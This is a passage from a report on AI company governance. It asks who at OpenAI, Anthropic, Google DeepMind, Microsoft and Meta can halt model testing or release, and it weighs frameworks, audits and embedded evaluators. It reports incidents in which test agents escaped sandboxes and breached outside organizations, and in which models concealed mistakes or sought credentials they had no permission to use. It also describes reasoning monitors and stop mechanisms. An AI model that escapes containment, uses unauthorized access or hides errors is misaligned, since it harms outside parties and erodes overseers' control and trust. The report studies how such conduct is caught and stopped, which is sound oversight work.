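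| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the breach | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on" several signs. OpenAI uses gentler wording but accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response, so the evidence of missed warnings does not rest on the word of former employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarize a similar account from a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, in which engineers saw unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

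It is less clear why the warnings went no further. Outsiders rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of who knew what. The company let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR (2026) and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for a total of six days. They focused on how the models behaved between July 7 and July 13, so their review offers little independent evidence about staff decisions in May and June.

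### Who had authority over testing

The Preparedness Framework applies mainly when OpenAI puts a model into use. It can cover important agents that only OpenAI's staff use, and the company may choose to apply it to a model during development if it expects severe risks. But the main model in the incident was a research prototype that OpenAI was testing and did not intend to release. The framework does not name anyone who must approve a test beforehand or who can halt one.

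This gap is made worse because OpenAI tests how dangerous a model is before deciding which safeguards it needs. It turned some safeguards off for these tests, because testers learn little about a model's ability to carry out an attack if it refuses to try. The most dangerous run may therefore take place before the advisory group has any results to review. The US Navy likewise cannot fully test a submarine without taking it to sea, but its SUBSAFE program requires approval before sea trials.

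OpenAI had a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. It covers released models and, "in some cases", internal risks from models that evade oversight. It also refers to a plan for responding to safety incidents, so the company had a procedure. But after the incident OpenAI promised to clarify who could pause or end such activity and who could approve a restart, which suggests that staff had not been sure.

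Critics had seen part of the problem earlier. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the 2025 version's attention to the company's internal use of misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. But it criticized the required level of assurance as so vague that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Some people at OpenAI clearly could shut down a system, since responders took the compromised service offline on July 5. But the leaders responsible for the response that day did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although one team had seen it in May and on-call staff had traced it in June. They treated the problem as a security fault, repaired it and let testing resume. Similarly, FAA test pilots knew about Boeing's more powerful version of MCAS, but other FAA offices did not. Giving the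 Safety Advisory Group a veto would have made little difference unless someone had also told the group about the problem.

A lack of information is a weaker explanation for the decision on June 27. The responders had traced the activity to a test whose agents were using the service in ways nobody intended, and the on-call staff still judged that the test could continue. They may have expected a test of hacking ability to set off security alarms. A rule that any escape from the test environment stops the run would have made that judgment unnecessary, but it would also interrupt some harmless tests.

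*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts see the incident mainly as a failure of basic security. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that it happened both because the models had improved faster than expected and because the company could have done things better. Good evidence supports the security explanation. OpenAI had not applied the protections in its public products to these tests, and it later found that using ChatGPT's standard setup could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. It also had software that monitors models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

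Better security might well have prevented the intrusion, regardless of who was in charge. But someone had to decide whether the tests needed it, and the release process did not require anyone to consider that question.

### What OpenAI changed

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Leadership can evidently stop work at considerable cost when it wants to, though this pause followed a public embarrassment.

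OpenAI also now uses software to monitor models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, during training and testing that involve tools. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If the software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

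This reverses the burden of proof, because work now stops unless someone can show that the alarm is false, whereas in June it continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. SUBSAFE treats missing records the same way. One weakness is that the research teams help judge the alarm and may not want to lose their experiment. OpenAI is working on ways to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

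In November the company described a new stop mechanism in OpenAI's *Control Room*. This central system tracks the models running across OpenAI's research computers and can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the system fails. According to *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026), one reason for the change was an alert that had not led to the expected stop.

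Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, the ability to stop a system, from institutional control, which requires people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use that ability. Control Room improves technical control, but it would not have helped on June 27, when the staff chose not to stop the test.

On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. Some involved models that concealed mistakes or looked for login credentials they had no permission to use. It also set up a procedure for publishing such cases, in which any employee can flag an incident for review by safety and alignment teams. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership.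 As at BP, the executives who decide the appeal have a commercial stake in the outcome. The appeal covers only whether to publish the incident, not whether to stop the work. OpenAI has also begun to admit outside assessors, whose powers a later section examines.

Requiring approval before training continues would be a larger change. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, this documentation would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still writing the rules. If it adopts them, reviewers could examine a model well before the release decision, but their power would depend on whether they could reject a weak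 case or only comment on it.

OpenAI decided on August 7 that its new model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that it had, the first model to do so. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In mid-August, some training and testing of Astra met OpenAI's new security requirements, but a significant number of other tasks remained paused.

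This satisfied the framework if the new requirements counted as adequate safeguards. OpenAI's leadership, which wanted to finish the model, also had the authority to decide whether they did. The board could have reversed leadership's decision, but only if the directors knew enough about the safeguards to disagree.

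## Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

At OpenAI, safety reviewers advise the chief executive, who makes the decision. Four other large developers also leave ordinary release decisions to senior people inside the company, but they divide authority differently. Anthropic requires a second approval, from the officer responsible for its safety policy. At Google DeepMind, councils decide. Microsoft relies on the executives who run its AI governance program, and Meta relies on senior decision-makers not named in its framework.

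### Scores for twelve frameworks

In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

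In this study, governance covers who makes decisions, who challenges them, who audits them and what the board oversees. The median governance score was 20 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every governance criterion would have scored 75 percent, the widest such gap in any part of the study. Governance may be the easiest part to improve, because companies can copy arrangements from older industries, while some methods for analyzing AI risk do not exist yet.

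Only four of the twelve frameworks scored above zero for putting a particular executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75 percent. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25 percent for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, had helped write the standard they used to score the companies, and a different standard might have produced a different ranking. They scored whether a commitment was present, not its quality. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score of 34 percent applies to a version no longer in force.

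### Two signatures at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts assess the risks of the company's models every three to six months and draft a Risk Report, which other employees criticize. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the responsible scaling officer then judge whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors. The directors normally see employees' objections only after the decision.

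The responsible scaling officer also approves individual decisions to develop or deploy a model, reviews major contracts, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy, and interprets it where it is unclear. If both signatures are required in practice, the officer can block the chief executive, which nobody on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can do. But the policy contains no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two. It also does not specify who appoints or dismisses the officer, and the veto would be weak if the chief executive could replace the officer.

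In October 2024 the officer was Jared Kaplan, who was also a co-founder and the chief science officer, according to AI Productivity. Schuett puts a chief scientific officer at the head of the first line, among the people who build the product. A safety officer who also holds that role knows the models well but lacks managerial independence from the people who build them.

Risk Reports also cover models that only Anthropic's staff use, if the company judges that they pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. A procedure built around releases would miss these models. However, Anthropic has 30 days after making that judgment to publish its analysis, and staff may already be using the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a separate review before internal deployment.

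Anthropic might argue that a dangerous model adds little to the total danger because rivals already have similar ones. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Risk Report also needs approval from both the board and the Trust, so either can veto it. The policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a major role, but presumably it is the two people who want to go ahead.

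### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust's main power is over the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the Trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. One of those four seats was vacant, which reduced the Trust's majority to an even split, and the chief executive, who is also a director, could break ties.

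In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. These powers help it learn of problems, but the reviewers can only comment. To stop a release in an ordinary case, the Trust would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the release could happen first.

The share sale also strengthened the founders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that a single special share would give the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, and expects the Trust to run the company only after enough founders have left (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The agreement governing the Trust was not public in October, so outsiders could not check its terms.

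Anthropic's filing warned investors that they might find it hard to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. This difficulty protects Anthropic's leaders from shareholders who want faster releases, much as an eight-year term protects the director of Naval Reactors, but it equally protects them from shareholders who think the leaders are being reckless.

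### Requirements that became goals

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to having stricter safeguards in place if a model passed a certain level of capability. The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own safety roadmap consists of public goals rather than hard commitments.

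Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for changing its policy. Tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Some of the security measures that the old policy implied may also be impossible without government help. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies determine how fast development proceeds.

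These are serious arguments, but a binding rule is most valuable when following it is burdensome, and Anthropic changed its rules before it reached the levels at which they would have been most burdensome. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose such changes, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Trust but does not need its consent. In SUBSAFE, a program manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs a waiver from someone else, whereas a company that turns the requirement into a goal no longer needs one.

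Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over its rivals, or if all the relevant rivals have strong safeguards that it cannot yet match. Both conditions depend on its own judgment of its competitors.

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI research so automated that it doubles the pace of progress. On November 9, 2026, the company published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the company told investors the next day that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Whether that requirement now applies depends on whether a company can cross the threshold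 before any of its models does, and the responsible scaling officer interprets the policy.

### Delays and who ordered them

Anthropic's leaders have held back work on its models. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said the company withheld its Mythos model from release for four months. On November 30, 2026, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No security incident had prompted the delay.

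Nolan (2026) also reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic might extend the delay in January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

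A delay before training, unlike a veto over the model's release, comes early enough to change the model. The delay may also have cost less than it appeared to, since the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. But the chief executive supported the delay, so it does not show that anyone at Anthropic could stop a chief executive who wanted to continue.

### Dissent and missed incidents

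Anthropic's staff can anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the responsible scaling officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. Complaints about the officer go to a director. The board gets a summary every quarter. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report and can compare it with what they know.

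These channels work best for breaches of a written rule. An employee who thinks a permitted decision is dangerous has no breach to report, and neither did the Boeing delegate who raised concerns about MCAS. Such an employee can still criticize the draft Risk Report or speak publicly. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests alignment at Anthropic, said publicly that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and stayed in his job. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who thought the laboratories were gambling with people's lives, resigned.

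These channels can help only if someone has noticed the problem. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into another company, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access.

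The search missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material to share with the outside evaluators at METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The responsible scaling officer could not have stopped these tests without knowing that something was wrong with them. Requiring someone to check the connection and sign a record of the check, as SUBSAFE does for a valve, might have exposed the mistake before the tests began.

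### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, has a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews its projects against Google's AI principles. Its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from very advanced systems. Google, the parent company, has its own Trust and Compliance Council.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, lists capabilities that could cause severe harm and sets an alert threshold below each. When tests show that a model has reached a threshold, staff write a response plan for one or more of the councils to approve. Before general release of a model with such a capability, the appropriate body must also find the safety case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

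A council that must approve a safety case can stop a release by refusing, so on paper it has more power than OpenAI's advisory group. But the framework lists the councils only as examples of who might decide, and does not specify which one does or what happens if Google's leadership disagrees with the decision. The members are mostly senior people from the company, so a council may spread responsibility without adding much independence.

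Google DeepMind, then called DeepMind, spent years seeking a more independent legal structure from Google, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another research group, and made the combined laboratory responsible for Gemini. Its leaders now have to both deliver one of Google's most important products and keep it safe.

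Reviewers who can block a general release have less power if the company can first offer the same model under another label. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public as an "experimental" model and published the model's first safety documentation some weeks later.

### Microsoft and the Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft builds its own models and sells products based on OpenAI's. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, staff assess a model's dangerous capabilities before and after adding safeguards, then recommend whether to deploy it. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. The framework also provides for internal audit, board oversight, and a pause if Microsoft cannot reduce a risk enough.

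In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct requiring that its models never resist correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues approve of the rule but point out that it does not specify who controls the shutdown switch and decides to use it.

Microsoft shared its best-known safety body, the Deployment Safety Board, with OpenAI. The board was supposed to review powerful new models before either company released them. In late 2022, without the board's approval, Microsoft gave users in India a test version of its Bing search engine that included an early version of the still unreleased GPT-4. Kevin Roose reported this in the New York Times in June 2024, relying partly on the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that some had, and that the board had not reviewed them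 beforehand.

OpenAI's directors learned of the lapse informally. In *The Optimist*, a 2025 biography of Sam Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey writes that an employee told one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also writes that Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

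The test was small, and nobody has linked it to serious harm. The case is still useful because the companies had set up what many reformers ask for, a joint body that reviews a model before release. Microsoft could bypass the body because it already had the model and could run it on its own servers. Kokotajlo said the board did nothing to stop the wider release after learning of the tests. The Navy's submarine safety office, by contrast, can hold up a certificate that the builders need.

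### Meta's automated reviews

In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, which had examined problems such as unfair treatment of different groups of users. The Information reported that most of its members moved to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to work on responsible AI, which is the usual argument for embedding, but they lost their separate management line.

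In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its privacy and integrity reviews of new features, which cover harms such as misuse of personal data and violent content. Previously, a product team generally needed approval from human reviewers before launch. Under the new process, the team fills out a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team itself then confirms that it has met them.

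Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones. This is sensible if the system sorts decisions correctly. But a questionnaire depends on a product team recognizing and describing its own risks, and Boeing's description of MCAS shows how that can go wrong. In October 2025 Meta also laid off some of the people who had done the reviews.

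These reviews mostly concern everyday products. In February 2025, Meta published a Frontier AI Framework for catastrophic risks. Under the framework, the company would not release a model that reached "high" risk, and would stop developing one that reached "critical" risk, until it had reduced the risk. Researchers inside and outside the company contribute to the assessment, and senior decision-makers review it. The framework does not name a person or office that must apply these rules.

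The table sets out how the four companies divide the main powers, as far as their documents reveal.

| Power | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing requirements | Chief executive and scaling officer propose, board approves | The company | The company | The company |
| Testing | In-house experts, some outsiders | In-house teams, some outsiders | In-house teams, some outsiders | In-house teams, some outsiders |
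| Signing | Chief executive and scaling officer | A safety or compliance council | Executives for AI governance, or delegates | Senior decision-makers |
| Stopping a release | Either signatory, apparently; in some cases the board or Trust | The council that reviews the safety case | The same executives | The same decision-makers |
| Overruling | Board | Presumably Google's leadership | Presumably the chief executive and board | Presumably Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most shareholder votes |

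### Specialists without authority

Interviews with AI ethics staff give some idea of the obstacles facing specialists who work among product teams without the power to stop them. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organizations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). The most common obstacles included a lack of accountability and incentives that did not reward ethics work. Companies often acted only after outside pressure, such as bad press.

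*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people in the technology industry. Ethics staff struggled to get attention from teams preparing a product launch. Their results were hard to measure, so companies that rewarded measurable goals placed little value on their work. They relied on personal relationships with product teams, but frequent reorganizations broke those relationships. Raising a problem could put their careers at risk, especially if they came from a marginalized group. The safety professionals Balu interviewed in Australia's resources industry also depended on persuasion.

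*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes a fairness checklist designed with 48 practitioners. The participants thought a formal checklist could help employees raise concerns, because they could point to a step in the process instead of making a personal objection. The participants also worried that colleagues would tick the boxes without thinking.

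These studies rely on what ethics staff said about their own work, and product managers might have described the same disputes differently. Most interviewees worked on fairness and similar harms rather than weapons or loss of control. A safety team that finds that a model can help make a pathogen will probably get attention faster than one that finds that a hiring tool is biased.

Some of the obstacles have shrunk since then. Specialists can now cite written thresholds in safety frameworks, and tests of dangerous capabilities produce numbers that managers find harder to ignore. At Anthropic, safety staff also have an executive whose duties include getting them resources. Reorganization remains a problem, as OpenAI's and Meta's teams found. Unless a framework gives specialists a say in the decision, they still have to persuade someone else to act after showing that a model has crossed a threshold.

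## The White House accord, the law and outside evaluators

At all five AI companies, insiders decide whether a model is safe enough, except in the unusual cases where Anthropic's Trust must agree. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, most of these companies promised to let more people check their work. Six companies signed an accord with President Trump on controls and audits, and Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their organizations. These promises add a good deal of checking but give the people doing it hardly any power to stop a company from going ahead.

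### Four layers of control

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI, on September 29 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

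The accord has four layers. Each company must have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and keep the models from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

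The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on. The table shows these dates beside the six powers.

| Layer | Deadline | Powers it holds | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Plan by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 | Writing requirements, doing the work | Only if the company's own standards provide for it |
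| Internal team | Formed by December 31 | Checking | Not specified |
| External auditor | Hired by December 31 | Checking | No |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet by January 31 | Overseeing the checkers | Not specified, though a board could give it this power |

The accord does not specify who has the power to approve waivers or sign the certificate, so a company could build all four layers and still leave both powers with its chief executive.

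The accord's most promising provision requires the team and the committee to ensure that "any issues" are "remediated", as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The committee could argue that this duty lets it hold back a model until the company has fixed a problem. But the accord sets no deadline for repairs, so the company could argue equally well that it may release the model first. SUBSAFE is clearer because it requires a shipyard to resolve certain audit findings before the submarine moves to the next stage.

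The accord does improve on some company frameworks by covering training as well as deployment. Its first layer would have covered the research prototype behind OpenAI's July intrusion, which the company's framework left out. Someone would still have had to decide to stop the test. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, companies are to "empower" their internal teams, but the text does not specify what a team may do when executives dismiss its warnings.

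The companies also control the standard that the auditors will apply, because an auditor has to assess whether the controls operate "as intended" and the company decides what it intends. A weak control that works as designed would pass. The companies must hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, and Stan points out that the audits have no completion deadline.

### Internal audit as a model for the second layer

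A company could build the accord's second layer as an internal audit department, the third line in the three lines model. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues proposed how an AI company might do this. A chief audit executive would draw up a plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board would approve it. The auditors could work at three levels.

| Level | What auditors might examine | How fast the findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
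|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous capabilities reflect the model's real behavior | Fast | High |
| Systems | Whether monitoring and access controls work in daily use | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Whether warnings reach the board and who can override a safeguard | Slowest | Low |

The main benefit is at the lower two levels of the table. Outside evaluators already test models, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outsiders check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. Outside checks also mostly miss models that only a company's staff use. Governance audits are relatively cheap, and their findings stay current longer because reporting lines change less often than models do.

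OpenAI's July incident suggests that such audits could be useful. In the spring, an auditor could have asked staff what happens when an agent escapes and who is allowed to end the test, and might have found that they were unsure. Asking these questions does not require special knowledge of machine learning.

Audits at the model level are harder. They need scarce specialists, and new ways of getting around a model's safeguards can make a good result worthless within weeks. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases occur roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of only the current model would miss most of them. More frequent audits would slow the developers down. The researchers suggest auditing different levels at different intervals. They also suggest combining a chief audit executive inside the company with outside specialists, to balance secrecy against independence.

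They also repeat Schuett's concern that auditors may struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders. The proposal describes a design and its trade-offs but reports no trial results, so its case rests on experience in other industries. Even a good audit department would not stop releases, because internal auditors leave those decisions to management.

The accord's second layer does not quite fit this model. Its team must check the controls and make sure the company fixes them. Auditors usually avoid responsibility for fixing what they check, because they would later have to judge their own work. A company that wants real independence in this layer would need to split the two jobs.

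### Who chooses the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own external auditor. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to the same feature in several laws and bills. These measures are based on a proposal in which the government sets safety goals and licenses private "independent verification organizations", which compete to certify developers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot program with up to five such organizations, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it from liability. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. A similar bill in California, SB 813, failed this session.

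Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than a government agency can, and that competition will keep their standards up to date. LawAI replies that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers. Competition could then lower standards, because a verifier may lose a client by failing its model and attract others by being lenient.

Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and most people still find those audits useful. But financial auditors work to standards that the client did not write, and at listed companies American law makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring them. The accord's board committee could likewise be responsible for hiring safety auditors. The timetable makes this difficult, because companies must hire an auditor by December 31 and their committees need only aim to meet a month later. Where no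 suitable committee exists yet, management will presumably choose the auditor.

LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the danger loses its own money, so it has a reason to inspect carefully and charge reckless companies more. This works well for losses that are frequent enough to price. But insurers have no history of claims for the worst dangers from AI, and the damage could exceed everything they own. An insurer has little reason to distinguish between a very large disaster and a larger one if either would bankrupt it.

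### What the law requires inside a company

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet those duties. Under the code's eighth commitment, as Gomez and colleagues summarize it, a signatory must "define, allocate, and document responsibility" for assessing how it manages systemic risks, meaning the large-scale dangers of its most capable models. It must report the results to its board or an equivalent body, which is responsible for oversight. The company decides how to organize the assessment and whether its own staff or an outside firm does it.

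The code also commits companies to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, using criteria they write themselves. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, however, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall cannot undo harm already done, but the possibility of one gives companies a reason to take the Commission's earlier questions seriously.

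California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's "internal governance practices" for putting it into effect and how the company reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses one extensively in-house. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers, and large developers must give those staff a way to report anonymously. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, and to report incidents within 72 hours.

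Neither state law specifies who must approve a release or requires that anyone be able to refuse one. Each company sets its own thresholds and chooses its own decision-makers. SB 53 can still strengthen an internal veto, because a company that writes one into its framework must honor it or risk a fine. But that risk also gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave a veto out and keep the framework vague.

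The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes both as transparency bills and reports that Amodei, whose company backed them, no longer thinks transparency is enough. He wants qualified third parties to test models and an agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous ones, much as the FAA certifies aircraft. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likewise proposes letting the government "block or deter" deployments that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. That power is of limited use if the agency does not know what the company's employees know, as the 737 MAX showed.

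### Evaluators with an employee's access

An evaluator who works inside a company has a better chance of learning what its employees know. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed on September 12 that every leading AI company give outside evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Altman then did the same for OpenAI.

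Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls to slow the race toward AI ‘superintelligence’*, reports that evaluators at Anthropic will stay permanently, see what its own risk-assessment teams see and publish without the company's editorial control. *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report of a CNBC story, adds that limited redactions are possible. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the work had begun by November, and proposes that the law require embedded evaluators.

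This is much deeper access than outsiders have usually had. The three researchers who reviewed OpenAI's July incident had six days at its offices. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI in a letter whether it had restricted what the researchers could see. The question does not show that it had, but outsiders cannot easily answer it. Evaluators who stay for months can notice gaps in what the company shows them and ask engineers working nearby about them.

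Permanent access could also have helped with the warnings that OpenAI missed. An evaluator who talked to several teams might have connected reports that never reached the leaders in charge of the response. The evaluator could then have told the company and, if it did nothing, the public.

Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models for Anthropic, OpenAI and others, told CNBC that evaluators have no veto. According to 凤凰网, he said that evaluators can find and record risks the developer missed, which forces the company to make an informed decision, but the company still decides. He also warned that some serious risks may appear only under conditions that no evaluator tries.

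### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei cited banking as a precedent, because some bank supervisors work alongside the bank's employees. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues argued that the plan similarly places evaluators inside the company but leaves out everything that makes bank supervisors effective. A bank cannot cut off a supervisor's pay after a disagreement. The bank also knows in advance that a supervisor who is ignored can move from a question to a warning and then to an order, and can freeze a product or block a dividend if necessary. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider an evaluator without these protections and powers to be an auditor, whose audit comes after the training run.

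The last part of that criticism is too harsh on Anthropic's pledge, which covers training itself. An evaluator present during a run can warn of problems before it ends. The right to publish also puts some pressure on a company, particularly one with public shareholders. But the central point is still correct, because a company willing to accept the bad publicity can go ahead.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose turning the evaluator into a supervisor. An independent body would pay the supervisors from a fund to which all the participating companies contribute. A concern would go to a named senior person, then the company's board, and then the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could stop a company from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment).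 The person holding this power would not report to the chief executive.

They cite OpenAI's July incident to support the power over agents, but it only partly fits their proposal because nobody at OpenAI asked for permission to let the agents out. A supervisor would have needed the power to stop a test already under way and enough information to know that it had gone wrong.

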